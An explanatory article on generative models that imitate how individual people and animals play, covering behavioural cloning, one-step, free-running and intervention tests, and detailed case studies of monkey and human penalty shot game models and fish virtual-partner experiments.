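# Generative models that copy how individual people and animals play, and how far they can be trusted for studying strategic interaction

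## What a generative model of behaviour is and how it can be tested

A generative model of behaviour is a statistical model that researchers fit to recordings of what people or animals did. It can then generate new sequences of actions in situations the researchers give it. The recordings may be chess games from a public server, joystick movements, or choices between two gambles. A fitted model is called a clone when it stands in for the player or population that was recorded. An ideal clone has the player's habits, makes the same mistakes, and varies its play as much as the player does.

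Clones have several uses. Researchers can run simulated experiments on them that would be impossible with live subjects. Iqbal and Pearson (2017), in *A Goal-Based Movement Model for Continuous Multi-Agent Tasks*, fitted a model to monkeys playing a penalty shot video game, then simulated bouts in which they chose each side's initial intentions. Game developers want artificial opponents that are enjoyable to play against, and a merely strong program often isn't. Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, have in mind a training partner that works on one person's weaknesses. Psychologists would like replacement participants, since recruiting people takes time and money. In all of these uses, the clone will eventually face situations that are not in the recordings. A training partner, for example, is of little use if it plays sensibly only against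 the opponents its original faced.

### One policy for everyone, or one for each player

If one football player always shoots penalties to the left and another always shoots to the right, a model that pools 100 recorded kicks from each will predict left half the time. This prediction matches the combined data but describes neither player. A goalkeeper relying on it could only guess which way to dive, while one who knew who was kicking and which side that player always chose could dive the correct way every time.

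The pooled model is a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each state of the game, written p(action | state). Identity conditioning adds a code i for who is playing, making the policy p(action | state, i), so one model can give "left" a probability of 1 for one player and 0 for another in the same state. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that without i, even a model with unlimited data from k players, each equally represented in every state, learns the average of their policies, (1/k) Σ pᵢ(action | state).

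The usual way to fit such a policy is behavioural cloning. The data are pairs of a state s and the action a that the player took in it, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, that is, to maximise the log-likelihood

Σₜ log p(aₜ | sₜ, i).

Researchers often report the average of this sum with its sign reversed, so that lower is better. On the 200 penalties, the pooled model scores log 2, or about 0.69 per kick, and a model that captures how each player behaves scores 0. A model that gives probability 0 to something the player then does gets an infinitely bad score. If a player shoots left 60% of the time, the best fixed probability to give a left shot is 0.6.

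A model can turn that 0.6 into a kick in two ways. It can sample, which picks left 60 times in 100, as the player does, or it can always take the most probable action, which is left every time. Always choosing left predicts the player's next kick correctly more often (60% of the time, against 52% for sampling), but any goalkeeper would soon notice the pattern. A setting called temperature moves a model between the two methods. At 1, the model samples from the probabilities it has learned, and near 0 it almost always takes the most probable action.

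The sampling temperature can greatly affect how well a model plays. Zhang and colleagues trained a chess model only on games by players rated up to 1000 on the online server Lichess. At a temperature of 0.001, where the model almost always chooses its most probable move, it played at about 1500. Weak players blunder in different ways, so choosing the most probable move works like a majority vote and removes many of their individual blunders. This is useful for building a stronger chess program, but it makes the model a poor copy of a 1000-rated player. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes the same effect in the weakest of the Maia models, a family of chess programs trained on human games at different rating levels.

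The most direct way to handle the code i is to train a separate model for each player. Earlier chess work did this for 400 people by further training a copy of a general model on each person's games. This works, but every new player needs another training run and another stored model. A shared model can instead take a label or a style vector, a learned list of numbers that serves as the player's code, so similar players can share most of what the model has learned. A few example games may be enough to add a new player. Omi and colleagues freeze the shared model and learn only the new player's vector, from 100 games. Some methods turn a set of games into a vector that identifies the player, but they cannot produce moves. Recognising a player from the moves alone (stylometry) is therefore weak evidence that a model can play like that person.

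### One-step prediction

The easiest test to run is one-step prediction. The researcher gives the model a recorded state, compares its prediction with what the player did next, and moves on to the next recorded state whatever the model predicted. The predictions can be scored by log-likelihood, but chess researchers mostly use move-matching accuracy, which *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) defines as the fraction of positions in which the model's top choice is the move the human made. The highest accuracy a model can reach depends on how predictable the player is. Even a perfect model of our 60% penalty taker will match only about 60% of the kicks, so a modest accuracy may reflect a variable player as much as a poor model.

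A model that predicts a player's choices well has picked up regularities in the situations the player actually reached, but it may still be unable to play. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin, in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, compare such a model to a forecast that tomorrow's weather will be like today's, which beats chance but cannot simulate a week of weather. In their example task, one symbol pays off with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and the probabilities swap without warning after 15 trials. They generated choices from a standard learning model and fitted two simple rules to them. One rule repeats the previous choice with a fixed probability and ignores rewards. The other tends to stay after a win and switch after a loss. The repetition rule predicted the choices better, but when run alone it could not follow the swap at all.

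This is because the rule uses the learner's real history during prediction. When the learner switches, the rule is wrong for one trial, then copies the new choice. When the rule runs on its own, it can only repeat its own past choices.

### Free-running simulation

In free-running simulation, the model acts on states that its own earlier actions produced. Researchers can no longer match each action to a recorded one, so they compare overall patterns with those in the recorded data, such as how quickly choices change after a swap or how widely paths spread across a screen. This comparison can reveal mode collapse, in which a model reproduces only a few of the patterns in its data.

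Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, ran both tests on Centaur, a language model further trained on human choices from 160 psychology experiments. In a reversal task like the one above, with the swap after trial 50, Centaur predicted choices better than the larger Llama model it was built from. When it ran alone, its reversal was weaker than Llama's, and in some runs it kept choosing the same option to the end. A learning model generated the choices to be predicted in this task, so the comparison is not directly with people. *Centaur* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, reports a more favourable result from a simulation in which Centaur's behaviour matched the spread of strategies in the human population, measured by how much people weighed reward and information. Both findings can be right because they concern different statistics, and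 a free-running test checks only the patterns that researchers choose to compare.

Why should a good predictor fail when it runs alone? Behavioural cloning uses states that the real player reached, and a clone left to itself meets states that its own actions produce. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those in which the model is used. One uncharacteristic move can take the clone to a position unlike anything in the recordings, where its next move is more likely to be wrong as well. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this compounding error can get. Let ε be the clone's average error rate on the player's own states, T the number of steps, and J the total cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1. In the form that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction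 of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give,

J(clone) ≤ J(player) + T²ε.

The bound holds because the clone makes Tε errors on average along the player's path, and each error can at worst spoil all the remaining steps, at most T of them.

With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the expected number of errors is one if errors do not spread. The bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which allows an error at every step. Only an unusual clone would reach it. The clone must always err on the first step, never err in the other 99 recorded states (so its average is exactly 1%), and never return to those states. Ross and colleagues also cite a milder example from Kääriäinen, in which each output depends on the previous one, so an error persists until a second error cancels it. The formula they quote gives about 29 expected errors in 100 steps.

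This can't be taken too literally for copied players, for two reasons. First, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states the result for an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, and real players often don't. When a clone and a player both randomise, they will often differ without either being wrong. Second, some games are more forgiving than others. Ross and colleagues show that if the player could get back to familiar ground within a few steps of a mistake, the gap in performance between clone and player grows only in proportion to T, provided the clone's error rate is also low in the states it reaches by itself. Their method for achieving this low error rate, DAgger, lets the clone act, asks the expert what to do in the states it reached, and adds the answers to the training data. This requires access to the expert, so it can't be done with only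 an archive of old games.

The best measurements of the gap come from self-driving cars, where developers routinely score a system on recorded drives and then let it drive in simulation. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) reports a correlation of only 0.39 between mean squared error on recordings and driving success, though some other error measures did better, at above 0.6. Newer composite scores can do better still. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), one had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving performance across eight systems, though a few systems ranked differently on the two measures. But in *Lao Siji* (2026), longer training on recorded driving gave the lowest prediction error among related versions of a system and also added the most at-fault failures when the system drove. One-step scores seem good enough for discarding bad models but less reliable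 for choosing among the best.

### Strategic interaction and the intervention test

An interaction is strategic when the best action depends on what the other player does and the other player can adapt. In a penalty kick, shooting left works while the goalkeeper dives right, but not once the goalkeeper notices and adapts. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the simplest penalty game, where a shot scores exactly when the goalkeeper dives the other way, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose left or right with equal probability.

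That is also what the pooled model predicted for our two penalty takers. A researcher who looked only at the pooled kicks could conclude that both were playing the equilibrium, when both were completely predictable. Pooling can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Heterogeneity in Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* studied football players who faced the same opponents repeatedly. It finds most of them consistent with equilibrium play, but treating their different opponents as identical produces false evidence against it.

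The two tests described so far can miss adaptation. Suppose that every goalkeeper in the recordings tends to dive right, and that we have two clones of the player who shoots left 60% of the time. The first clone has a habit of shooting left, while the second shoots away from the side the goalkeeper tends to choose. Against the recorded goalkeepers, both can have the same one-step score and produce the same simulated kicks. Against a goalkeeper who tends to dive left, the first clone carries on as before and the second starts shooting right. We can't tell from the recordings which clone is the better copy.

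An intervention test changes the opponent, the rules or the situation, and checks whether the model and the real player change in the same way. It is the most demanding of the tests because it requires new observations of the real player, or recordings set aside for testing in which the change had already happened. Passing the test only supports trusting the model for the kind of change that was tried. For example, a model that adjusts correctly to a new goalkeeper may go wrong when the goal gets wider.

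Namazova and colleagues came close to such a test with a task in which people make four forced choices between two options and then either one or six free ones. People explore more when they have six free choices left, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur did not reproduce this difference, even though it was trained on the task and predicted people's next choice about as well as a model built for such tasks. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, where the sorting rule changes without notice, it made many more errors than people do, both by continuing to use the old rule and by abandoning the correct one.

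How much this matters depends on what the clone is for. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) used the same Centaur in place of human participants in an automated search for theories of how people choose between two products. Language models proposed theories and designed experiments to separate them, Centaur supplied all the responses, and two theories remained after 25 rounds. On ten experiments with real people that were not used in the search, these theories had mean squared errors of 0.021 and 0.034, against 0.110 and 0.161 for the two textbook rules the search had started from. Jagadish and colleagues argue that the simulator only had to be right about the differences between rival theories, which is easier than reproducing behaviour exactly. They expect accuracy to matter more as the theories become more alike or the experiments move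 away from the training data. Their task was also relatively easy for a clone, because each choice was independent of the last and came without feedback, so errors could not compound, and there was no opponent to adapt to.

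## Monkeys in a penalty shot game: simulating both opponents from recorded play

*Latent goal models for dynamic strategic interaction* (Iqbal, Yin and colleagues, 2019) describes a generative model of pairs of rhesus macaques competing in a penalty shot video game. Both monkeys moved at the same time, and each could change course whenever the other did. The model generates the play of both sides, so a simulated shooter and goalie can respond to each other. It extends the model that Iqbal and Pearson described in 2017.

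### The game and the recordings

The two monkeys sat at right angles to each other, each with a joystick and a screen, and both screens showed the same picture. The shooter's joystick moved a round puck, which started at the left and could go in any direction. The goalie's joystick moved a vertical bar near the right edge, but only up and down. A goal line ran from top to bottom behind the bar. If the puck reached the line, the shooter got a drop of juice, and if it hit the bar, the goalie got one.

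A computer recorded the puck's two coordinates and the bar's height about 60 times a second. The full data set has 59,884 trials from 120 sessions. Monkey O was the shooter in 59 sessions, monkey Y in 55 and monkey E in 6. The same three monkeys and a fourth, D, played as goalies, and no monkey changed roles within a session. Between blocks of roughly 200 trials, the experimenters adjusted the speeds of the puck and the bar so that each side would win about half the time, which makes the win rates a poor guide to how well each monkey played.

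The usual tools of game theory don't suit this game well, because it has no short list of actions to count and no known best strategy to compare play with. Simple habits across trials explained little of the play, so a model mainly had to explain what happened within each trial. The result of a trial depended on the result of the one before in only 4 of the 120 sessions, and the puck's final height was only weakly related from one trial to the next. Shooters tended to start by moving right or straight down but finished at heights spread over the whole screen.

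### From a hidden goal to a joystick movement

The model assumes that at every moment each player has a hidden goal, a point on the screen that the player is trying to move the puck or the bar to. (This is unrelated to the goal line.) The hidden goal can move many times in one trial, for example when a shooter feints downwards and then turns up.

The model repeats the same steps for each player about 60 times a second. A neural network takes the state of the game (the positions and velocities of the puck and the bar) and computes a probability distribution for the player's next goal, which is the position the player is trying to reach. The model draws a goal from this distribution. A controller then turns the gap between the goal and the current position into a joystick movement, which moves the puck or bar. The new state becomes the input for both players' networks.

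The distribution is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted combination of bell curves, with 20 curves for each player. Curve k has a weight wₖ, a centre μₖ and a strength λₖ, and the network computes all three from the state. The model picks a curve with probability wₖ and then draws the new goal g, separately for each screen coordinate, from a normal distribution with a mean and a variance given by

gₜ ~ N( (gₜ₋₁ + λₖμₖ) / (1 + λₖ), σ² / (1 + λₖ) ).

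The mean is a weighted average of the old goal and the centre of the curve. If λₖ is 0, the goal stays where it was apart from some noise. A larger λₖ moves the goal further towards the centre.

Suppose heights run from −1 at the bottom of the screen to 1 at the top, and the shooter's goal is at 0.2. In the current state, the network gives a weight of 0.7 to a curve centred at 0.8 and a weight of 0.3 to a curve centred at −0.7, both with a strength of 0.5. If the model picks the upper curve, the mean of the new goal is (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.4. If it picks the lower one, the mean is (0.2 − 0.5 × 0.7) / 1.5 = −0.1. Iqbal and colleagues set σ to about 0.001, so the new goal will land almost exactly on one of these two values, and nearly all the randomness in how it moves comes from which curve the model picks.

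The controller is a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a standard engineering rule that computes a control signal from the current gap, the gap accumulated over time and the rate at which the gap is changing. With only the proportional part and a gain of 1, the control signal equals the gap. If the puck is at a height of 0.1 and the goal is at 0.4, the signal is 0.3. A joystick has a limited range, so the model passes the signal through the tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1. Since tanh(0.3) is about 0.29, the simulated shooter pushes the joystick up by 29% of its range, and the puck rises at 29% of its top vertical speed.

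Iqbal and colleagues call the function behind the mixture a value function, but they note that it is closer to a policy than to an expected reward. It describes where a player tends to aim, even when aiming there is a mistake. If a shooter kept steering into the bar, its value function would be high near the bar.

### Inferring the goals

The recordings contain positions but no goals, so the researchers had to infer the goals while fitting the model. To find out exactly how probable the model makes a recorded path, they would have to add up the probabilities of all the goal sequences that could have produced it, which is not feasible. Variational inference replaces this sum with an easier problem. A second network, the recognition network, takes a recorded path y and gives a distribution q(g | y) over the goals g that may lie behind it. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

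E_q[ log p(y, g) − log q(g | y) ],

where E_q is an average over goals drawn from q. This quantity can never exceed log p(y), the log-likelihood of the path, and it gets closer as q approaches the true distribution of goals given the path. The first term is high when the inferred goals account for the joystick movements and also move in the way the goal model predicts. The second keeps the recognition network from being more certain about the goals than the data justify.

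Different goals can still explain the same movements. A gentle push on the joystick could mean a nearby goal, or a distant one combined with a weak controller, so Iqbal and colleagues kept the controller purely proportional for the first 30 passes through the data and let it vary for another 500. When a monkey pushes the joystick as far as it will go, any goal far enough away in that direction fits equally well. They therefore penalised bell curves centred far outside the game area, because without this penalty the inferred goals ended up far off the screen. The goals usefully summarise where a player is heading, but treating them as measurements of what a monkey intended would go too far.

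### Simulated and real paths

For the detailed demonstrations, the researchers used 8,659 trials from the last ten sessions, all with monkey O as the shooter, and kept 15% for testing. On a test trial, the model's one-step predictions of the joystick signals follow the real ones closely. However, Iqbal and colleagues point out that this fit reflects how accurately the model maps recordings to goals, and not necessarily how well the generative part works. The recognition network is given the recorded movements, so it can infer goals that explain them. In a simulation there is no recording, so the generative part has to produce suitable goals alone.

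Free-running simulation is therefore the more informative test. Iqbal and Pearson used it to compare their mixture with two other models on about 7,000 trials from ten sessions. The first kept the goals and the controller but replaced the mixture with a deep latent Gaussian model, which turns random numbers into varied outputs by passing them through several layers of a neural network. The second, a variational recurrent neural network, predicted positions directly and kept a running summary of the path from step to step. The researchers plotted 250 puck paths from each model beside 250 real ones. The mixture reproduced all the main types of path. The other two models produced varied paths early in training but then lost that variety, a failure called mode collapse.

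Iqbal and Pearson attribute this to moments when a path can split. If a shooter in the same position sometimes turns up and sometimes down, a mixture can give each option its own bell curve. The other two models have to learn to sort random numbers into two separate groups of paths, which is harder. But larger or better-tuned versions of those two models might have kept more of the variety. The deep latent Gaussian model had only 25 hidden units per layer, and the researchers had shrunk the recurrent network when adapting it to the game.

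In the 2019 study, Iqbal and colleagues compared the full model with two simpler versions, one with a single bell curve instead of 20 and one with a linear function instead of the neural network. The full model had the smallest prediction error, and its simulated paths looked most like the real ones. They also had each model complete a test trial 100 times from the same point, and the full model produced the most varied endings. The simpler versions missed regularities in the data, played nearly the same way every time, or both.

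The worked example suggests why a single curve does badly. It can't put the goal at 0.4 in some runs and at −0.1 in others. The fitted goal might instead be the weighted average of the two, 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.25, which the shooter never has as a goal. With σ at 0.001, the simulated goal would also be almost exactly this value every time.

The researchers compared whole paths mostly by looking at plots, which are good enough to reveal mode collapse, where a type of path is missing, but much less useful for checking probabilities. If the real shooter turned upward from some position in 60% of trials and the simulated one in 40%, we might not notice, and a goalie that practised against the copy would learn to favour the wrong side. The probabilities of the 100 varied simulated endings are also hard to check, because the real trial ended in only one way. Checking them would take many real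 trials that passed through similar positions.

The inferred goals have better numerical support. Iqbal and colleagues used linear regression to predict the puck's final height from one variable at a time, at each moment of the trial. The shooter's inferred goal became a better predictor than the puck's velocity within the first half second. It remained better than both velocity and the shooter's gaze until 0.3 seconds before the end, when gaze overtook it, presumably because the shooter was then looking where the trial would be decided. The positions and velocities of both players together predicted the final height better than any of these variables alone, and adding the goals improved the prediction further.

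So the goals contain some information about how the trial will develop that the current state lacks. Part of this may be recent history, because the recognition network uses a stretch of the path, while the state includes only the latest positions and velocities. The regression also used goals inferred from real play, so it doesn't test whether the goals in a simulation move as they should.

### Whose play the model copies

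Iqbal and colleagues note that the state could include variables for player identity. But the model fitted to all 120 sessions had only two extra inputs, neither of which identifies the monkey. One was a number that rose steadily from 0 in the first session to 1 in the last. The other was a yes-or-no variable for the brain region the researchers were recording from in that session.

The session number might partly indicate which monkey was shooting, since the last ten sessions all had the same shooter. But it would be an unreliable substitute for identity, because the model could not distinguish a difference between monkeys from a change in one monkey over time. For instance, shooters' average number of direction changes per trial rose slightly over the experiment, which could be due to practice or to a change in which monkey was shooting.

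The fit to the last ten sessions avoids the problem for the shooter because it includes only one, monkey O. It models O as it played near the end of the experiment. Iqbal and colleagues identify only the shooter in these sessions, so the simulated goalie may be a blend of several monkeys. They also don't report the obvious test of individuality, fitting separate models to O and Y and checking that each predicts its own monkey better than the other one.

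Iqbal and Pearson proposed making identity an input so that one model could reproduce several styles of play, but didn't try it. *Bayesian nonparametric models characterize instantaneous strategies in a competitive dynamic game*, which studies people playing a version of the game, includes the opponent's identity in its model.

### Asking the model "what if" questions

Iqbal and colleagues argue that the model can be used to answer "what if" questions. In their one example, they stopped a trial partway through and had the model complete it 200 times with the goalie's goal set to the bottom of the screen and 200 times with it set to the top. They set the goalie's goal for only one time step and did not alter the shooter's. After that step, both goals changed in the usual way.

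The simulated shooter steered up when the goalie's goal started at the bottom and down when it started at the top. Neither player in the model has access to the other's goal, so the shooter could only be responding to the movement of the bar. When the puck swung up sharply, the goalie reversed sooner and the shooter tended to lose. The shooter was more likely to win when the puck's path was more ambiguous.

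Iqbal and Pearson had found something similar when they set both players' goals at the start of a trial. With the puck's goal at the bottom right and the goalie's at the top, the goalie set off in the wrong direction and had to turn back, and the puck's paths split late in the trial. When the goalie's goal was also at the bottom, the shooter changed course earlier, usually feinting upwards before going down.

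These simulations are good evidence that the model has learned to make the players interact, because a program that replayed recorded shooter paths could not have changed course when the bar did. But they don't test whether a real monkey would respond the same way, because no monkey faced the same change. An experimenter can't set a monkey's hidden goal, but could take over the bar in the middle of a trial, move it up or down at random, and compare the real shooter's response with the simulated one.

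The random movement would matter because the goalie in the recordings chose where to move the bar. The model assumes that the two players' goals are independent given the current state, and this assumption fails if something missing from the state influences both players. Jiang, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Neuronal mechanisms of dynamic strategic competition*, found such an influence in a similar game. Shooters tended to repeat a path that had just scored, and goalies' movements were correlated with the shooter's path in the previous trial.

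After a shooter scores at the top, the goalie may move its bar up early on the next trial because it expects a repeat, and the shooter may go up again out of habit. A model with no memory of earlier trials will learn from this that shooters sometimes follow the bar upwards. It will then underestimate how strongly a shooter would avoid a bar that an experimenter had moved up. Iqbal and colleagues found only weak connections between trials in their data, so the error there may be small.

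A simulation can also reach situations that the recordings don't cover. Iqbal and colleagues hope to explore situations with sparse data, but they doubt that the model would work in states with none. For example, they suspect that a model trained without any trials in which the puck first moved up couldn't predict those trials. The model couldn't predict them by mirroring the downward trials, because the monkeys didn't play symmetrically. Even a simulation that starts in a familiar state may drift into unfamiliar ones, because errors can compound over the roughly 240 steps of a four-second trial.

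I expect the network's answers to "what if" questions to be most reliable for changes that happened often in the recordings, such as a goalie starting to move down instead of up. The network would also produce a response to a bar that moved much faster than any the monkeys faced, but it would have had no examples of such speeds to learn from.

### Playing a monkey against a copy of its opponent

Iqbal and colleagues suggest using the model as a live opponent. To learn what is special about playing against another animal, neuroscientists often compare it with playing against a computer. But the computer usually plays differently too, so a difference in brain activity could come from its style of play. Iqbal and colleagues propose training the model on one monkey, then having another monkey play against both that monkey and the model. The model could play in real time because it needs only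 what is on the screen and the recent past.

Nobody seems to have published this experiment with a fitted copy yet. Jiang and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2019 study, came closest. In their version of the game, the puck crossed the screen at a constant speed and the shooter controlled only its height. Two monkeys played against several kinds of opponent. The simple computer opponent moved in a straight line to a random position. The replay opponent repeated movements that a monkey had made in earlier trials. In the decoy condition, the player faced a replay while another monkey sat in the opponent's place without a joystick.

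| Opponent | Moves like a monkey | Reacts to the player | Another monkey in the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live monkey, same room | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Live monkey, separate room | Yes | Yes | No |
| Replay with decoy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Replay | Yes | No | No |
| Simple computer | No | No | No |
| Fitted copy (proposed) | Yes, if accurate | Yes | No |

The monkeys won more often and changed direction less against the computer, the replay and the decoy than against live opponents. When the two monkeys played from separate rooms, their behaviour was indistinguishable from face-to-face play. Neurons in the middle superior temporal sulcus, a brain area that responds to faces, bodies and the actions of others, showed the same pattern, and their activity changed more strongly during live play. Both live conditions had an opponent that reacted, and the presence of another monkey seems to have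 made little difference.

They also share an opponent that is a real monkey, so the experiment can't separate the effect of facing a real monkey from the effect of facing an opponent that reacts. A fitted copy could, because it would react without being a monkey. If players and their neurons responded to the copy as they do to a live opponent, a reacting opponent would be enough to explain the results. A different response would be harder to interpret, because it might mean either that a live opponent matters in itself or that the copy was not good enough.

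The replay opponent is a clone that copies a monkey's movements on one trial exactly, and it would look exactly right if the shooter took the same path again. It becomes easier to beat when the new player does something else, because the recorded goalie still goes to where the puck went in the original trial.

For the proposed experiment to work, the copy's play would have to be indistinguishable from the original's. *A dual recurrent neural network model of human-like motion for artificial agents* (Knorr, Bremer and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test with people in virtual reality. Participants played a mirror game, in which partners copy each other's movements, then judged whether their partner was a person or a pair of neural networks trained on several people's movements. Both kinds of partner had the same virtual body, and the researchers switched between them from trial to trial.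 Participants were right about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The artificial partner moved more slowly than people did and followed them with a longer delay. An experimenter could use the same design with monkeys, because monkeys in separate rooms play as they do face to face and would see no sign of a switch.

Experiments with fish have gone further in putting a fitted model into a live interaction, though the model copied a species rather than an individual, and the fish were swimming together rather than competing. In *Reverse engineering the control law for schooling in zebrafish using virtual reality*, Li, Nagy and colleagues let two real zebrafish in separate tanks interact through moving projections of each other. Whenever one fish took the lead, the researchers could replace its follower with a simple controller closely related to the one in the monkey model. The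 interaction was qualitatively similar to that between two real fish.

*Closed-loop real-virtual interactions validate 3D model of social coordination in fish* (Escobedo, Reynaud and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers fitted a model to pairs of rummy-nose tetras, a small schooling species. When the model simulated both fish, their speeds, distances and directions closely matched those of real pairs. The researchers then projected a virtual fish, controlled by the model, into a bowl with a real one. These two aligned much less than two real fish did. The average cosine of the angle between their headings was 0.03, compared with 0.59 for two real fish. This average is 1 if the fish always point the same way and about 0 if their directions are unrelated.

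The real fish swam much faster than it had in the recorded pairs, possibly because of the lighting, and the virtual fish could not accelerate enough to keep up. Doubling the virtual fish's preferred speed raised the alignment to 0.29. A fast virtual fish that ignored its partner scored slightly higher (0.35) because it rarely turned and was easy to follow, but the two fish stayed further apart. Escobedo and colleagues conclude that the model had the right social rules but lacked the physical abilities of a real fish. The speed difference makes this plausible, but half of the alignment was still missing after they corrected for it.

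A copied goalie would not have quite this problem, because the game's software limits the bar's speed whoever controls it. But the monkey playing against the copy could change its own play. If the monkey found a position from which the copy defended badly, it could keep steering the puck there, and most trials might soon take place in states the original goalie had rarely faced.

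## People in the penalty shot game: the opponent's identity as an input

People may play differently against different opponents, but the model of the monkeys had no input for who the opponent was. *Bayesian nonparametric models characterize instantaneous strategies in a competitive dynamic game* (McDonald, Broderick and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that has one. In this study, people played a simpler version of the penalty shot game against both a human goalie and a computer program. The researchers fitted a separate model to each shooter, with an input indicating which of the two opponents was defending.

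### A human goalie and a program

All 82 participants played as the shooter while in a brain scanner. The puck crossed the screen at a constant speed in about 1.5 seconds, and the joystick controlled only its vertical movement. The goalie's bar sped up if the goalie kept pushing in the same direction. Each participant played about 200 trials. Before each trial, the screen showed either the word "Computer" or the name of the human goalie, whom the participant had met beforehand. Two people served as goalie across the study, but each participant faced only one. The shooter and the human goalie both earned more money by winning more often.

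The program followed the puck's height with a varying delay. Near the end of the trial, it chose a direction, up or down, at random and moved that way at full speed. Participants won between 34% and 83% of their trials against the human goalie and between 42% and 73% against the program. When asked afterwards which opponent had the better strategy, 41 chose the human and 41 chose the program. So neither goalie seems to have been clearly weaker, though they may have been hard to beat for different reasons, since a human goalie can learn a shooter's habits and the program made its last move at random.

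### Reducing play to one decision

The hidden-goal model of the monkeys produces a joystick movement at every moment. McDonald and colleagues noticed that most of their participants' paths were close to a series of straight lines at nearly full vertical speed, so they reduced play to deciding whether to change direction at each of about 95 moments in a trial. *Gaussian Process Models Characterize Other-Regarding Strategies Over Multiple Timescales* (McDonald, Broderick and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same participants, defines a change point as the puck's first vertical movement or any later switch between up and down. Change points made up about 4.6% of moments, or roughly four per trial.

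The policy π(s, ω) is the probability of a change at the next moment. The code ω is 1 for the human goalie and 0 for the program. The state s has seven variables:

- the puck's horizontal position
- the puck's vertical position
- the bar's vertical position
- the puck's vertical velocity
- the bar's vertical velocity
- the time since the last change of direction
- how far the participant had got through the trials against that opponent

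The model computes the policy as

π(s, ω) = Φ( f(s, ω) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If f is 0, the probability of a change is 50%, and if f is −1.7, it is about 4.5%, close to the average rate.

The function f comes from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Fitting it to a participant's recorded decisions gives more weight to functions that agree with them. It also gives a measure of uncertainty, which is larger where there are few recordings. Before any data come in, the model makes an assumption about how similar f should be in two situations x and x′, each described by all eight inputs:

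k(x, x′) = σ² exp( −Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)² / λᵢ² ).

Each input has its own length scale λᵢ. A short length scale lets f change a lot when that input changes a little, and a long one makes the input nearly irrelevant.

When the same state occurs against each goalie, the two inputs differ only in the opponent code ω, by 1, so the assumed correlation between the two values of f is exp(−1/λ²). With λ = 3 this is 0.89, and what the participant did against the human also affects the predictions for the program. With λ = 0.5 it is 0.02, and the model learns two almost separate policies. The fitting procedure chooses λ for each participant, so it pools the two sets of trials only to the extent that the participant played similarly in both.

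The participant's own velocity had the shortest length scale (a median of 0.18), followed by the time since the last change (0.23) and the participant's own vertical position (0.43). The bar's position and velocity mattered less. Experience mattered little, and most participants' paths looked much the same in the last ten trials as in the first ten.

### What an AUC of 94% measures

McDonald and colleagues held out 20% of each participant's moments for testing and report a median AUC (area under the curve) of 94%. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen moment just before a change higher than a randomly chosen moment without one, so guessing gives 50%. AUC is a better measure than accuracy here because a model that never predicted a change would be right about 95% of the time.

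However, an AUC of 94% still allows many false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose the scores for changes and for other moments follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold low enough to catch 80% of the changes would then also flag about 9% of the other moments. In a trial of 95 moments, it would catch 3.5 of the 4.4 real changes and raise about eight false alarms.

AUC also depends only on how the model ranks the moments, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged. But in a free-running simulation, a shooter that changed direction with half the right probability would make far fewer turns and trace quite different paths. Fitting by likelihood discourages such errors, but we can't tell from the AUC whether any remain.

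The three most influential inputs all describe the shooter's own recent movements, so one badly timed turn in a free-running simulation would distort all three at once.

Some of the 94% may come from detecting turns that had already begun rather than from predicting decisions. When a participant swings the joystick from fully up to fully down, it passes through the middle, so the puck slows before it reverses. The puck's velocity was the strongest input, so the model could have relied heavily on this slowing. A simulated puck that always moved at full speed would lack this cue.

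The held-out moments were also scattered through the same trials as the training moments. Most were within about a sixtieth of a second of a training moment, when the game looked almost the same. The score therefore doesn't measure how well the model would predict an entire new trial, let alone one against a new goalie. A harder test using the same recordings would be to fit the model only to trials against the human and then predict the trials against the program.

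To produce new play, the model would also need a way to choose whether the puck first moves up or down, since it gives the probability that the puck starts to move but not the direction. Each later change reverses the direction.

Jiang and colleagues later fitted the same kind of model to their two monkeys, with one policy for each animal as kicker and one for each as goalie. The four models had AUCs between 0.66 and 0.73. They call these scores comparable to those of the human models, but the human score of 0.94 is much higher. The gap does not show that monkeys are less predictable than people, because the monkeys' models predicted whether a player would move and had no velocities among their inputs. The joystick also set only the direction of movement, so the ball did not slow down before a turn. If slowing accounts for much of the human score, the monkeys' scores may be a better guide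 to how predictable these decisions are.

The monkeys' models did include the session number, which was a useful predictor. As the two animals kept playing each other, their strategies changed together and their movements grew more complex. People in the scanner changed little, but they played for less than an hour. A copy made from a player's early games may become outdated, particularly when the opponent is learning too.

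### The timing of the last move

The puck's final change of direction works like a shot because it commits the shooter. Jiang and colleagues calculate when this move should come in their human version of the game. The puck starts halfway up a screen 1,080 pixels high and moves vertically at 600 pixels per second. If neither player has moved yet, the puck needs at least 0.275 seconds to clear the bar (165 pixels) and 0.9 seconds to reach the edge of the screen (540 pixels). In a 1.92-second trial, the last move should therefore come between 1.02 and about 1.65 seconds after the start. Within that window, a later shot gives the goalie less time to react but also gives the puck less time to clear the bar. People made 78% of their last moves inside the window, and monkeys made 60% of theirs inside the window calculated for their version.

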